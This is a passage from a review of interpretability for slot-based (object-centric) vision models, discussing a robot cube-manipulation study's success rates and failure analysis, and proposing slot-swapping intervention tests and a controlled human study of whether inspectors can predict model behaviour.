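In the robot study by Li, Chapin and colleagues, the policy succeeded far more often with slots than with a summary vector or a coarse grid of patches, and some slots covered the cube, the goal marker and the arm. The policy may have worked because it followed those three slots, but these results don't establish that.

A comparison within the study shows why that doesn't follow. The policy with slots succeeded in 55.0% of attempts when it also received the goal's location as a separate input, but in only 31.0% when it didn't. The encoder was frozen, so the masks can't be used to tell the two policies apart. A slot may cover the goal marker perfectly in both cases, but the policy evidently couldn't get all the information it needed about the goal from the slots. With more exact camera measurements and sharper images, success rose to 68.7%, close to the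 71.7% of a policy that received the goal's true 3D position.

Li, Chapin and colleagues explained many of the failures without using the slots. A program classified each failed attempt from the arm's movements, using facts such as whether the gripper ever held the cube and how close it came to the goal. Better information about the goal cut the near misses from 31% to 2.5%, but didn't reduce the cases in which the robot never grasped the cube. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, the policy succeeded in 5.3% of attempts and never grasped the cube in 72%. The researchers attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras. An inspector could check this explanation by looking for a slot that still covers the cube just before a failed grasp.

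### Changing a slot and predicting the result

A direct test would change a slot inside the trained policy. Suppose the inspector believes that the robot finds the cube through one slot per camera. She could replace those two slots with ones from a moment when the cube was five centimetres further left, and change nothing else. If she is right, the arm should reach five centimetres further left. That result is much less likely to occur by accident than a drop in performance, which almost any damage to the input would cause. She should also make an equally large change to a background slot, which should have little effect.

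If the prediction fails, the policy might still normally use the slot she changed. Information about the cube could have leaked into other slots and sent the arm to the old position, or the new combination of slots might be unlike anything in training.

None of the studies in this section reports a test of this kind. The SCOUTER study changed pixels, the latent action study retrained its policies, and the concept slots and OCEAN rely on the model's structure to guarantee that the explanation is faithful. AwGA, the attribution score in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ranks slot models consistently across language models, but this doesn't show that changing a slot would change an answer as an inspector expects.

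They also don't include a controlled comparison between people who inspect slots and people who inspect distributed features. Such a study would need two equally accurate models with the same frozen encoder, one with slots and one that works from the patch vectors. People inspecting patch vectors should get the best available tools for grouping and reading them, because comparing slots with a raw list of numbers would be unfair. Both groups should see the same images, including many that the models get wrong.

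The main measure should be whether people can predict what the model will do after a change, such as turning the gray cube red or removing the cylinder. The researchers could also plant a shortcut in some of the models and record how often people find it, how long they take, and how often they report a shortcut in a model that has none. A third group should see only the images and the model's answers, because people can work out a lot from those alone. A fourth could see slots and masks with the importance scores shuffled. If that group felt as confident as the people who saw the real scores, the display would be making people confident whether or not the scores were informative.
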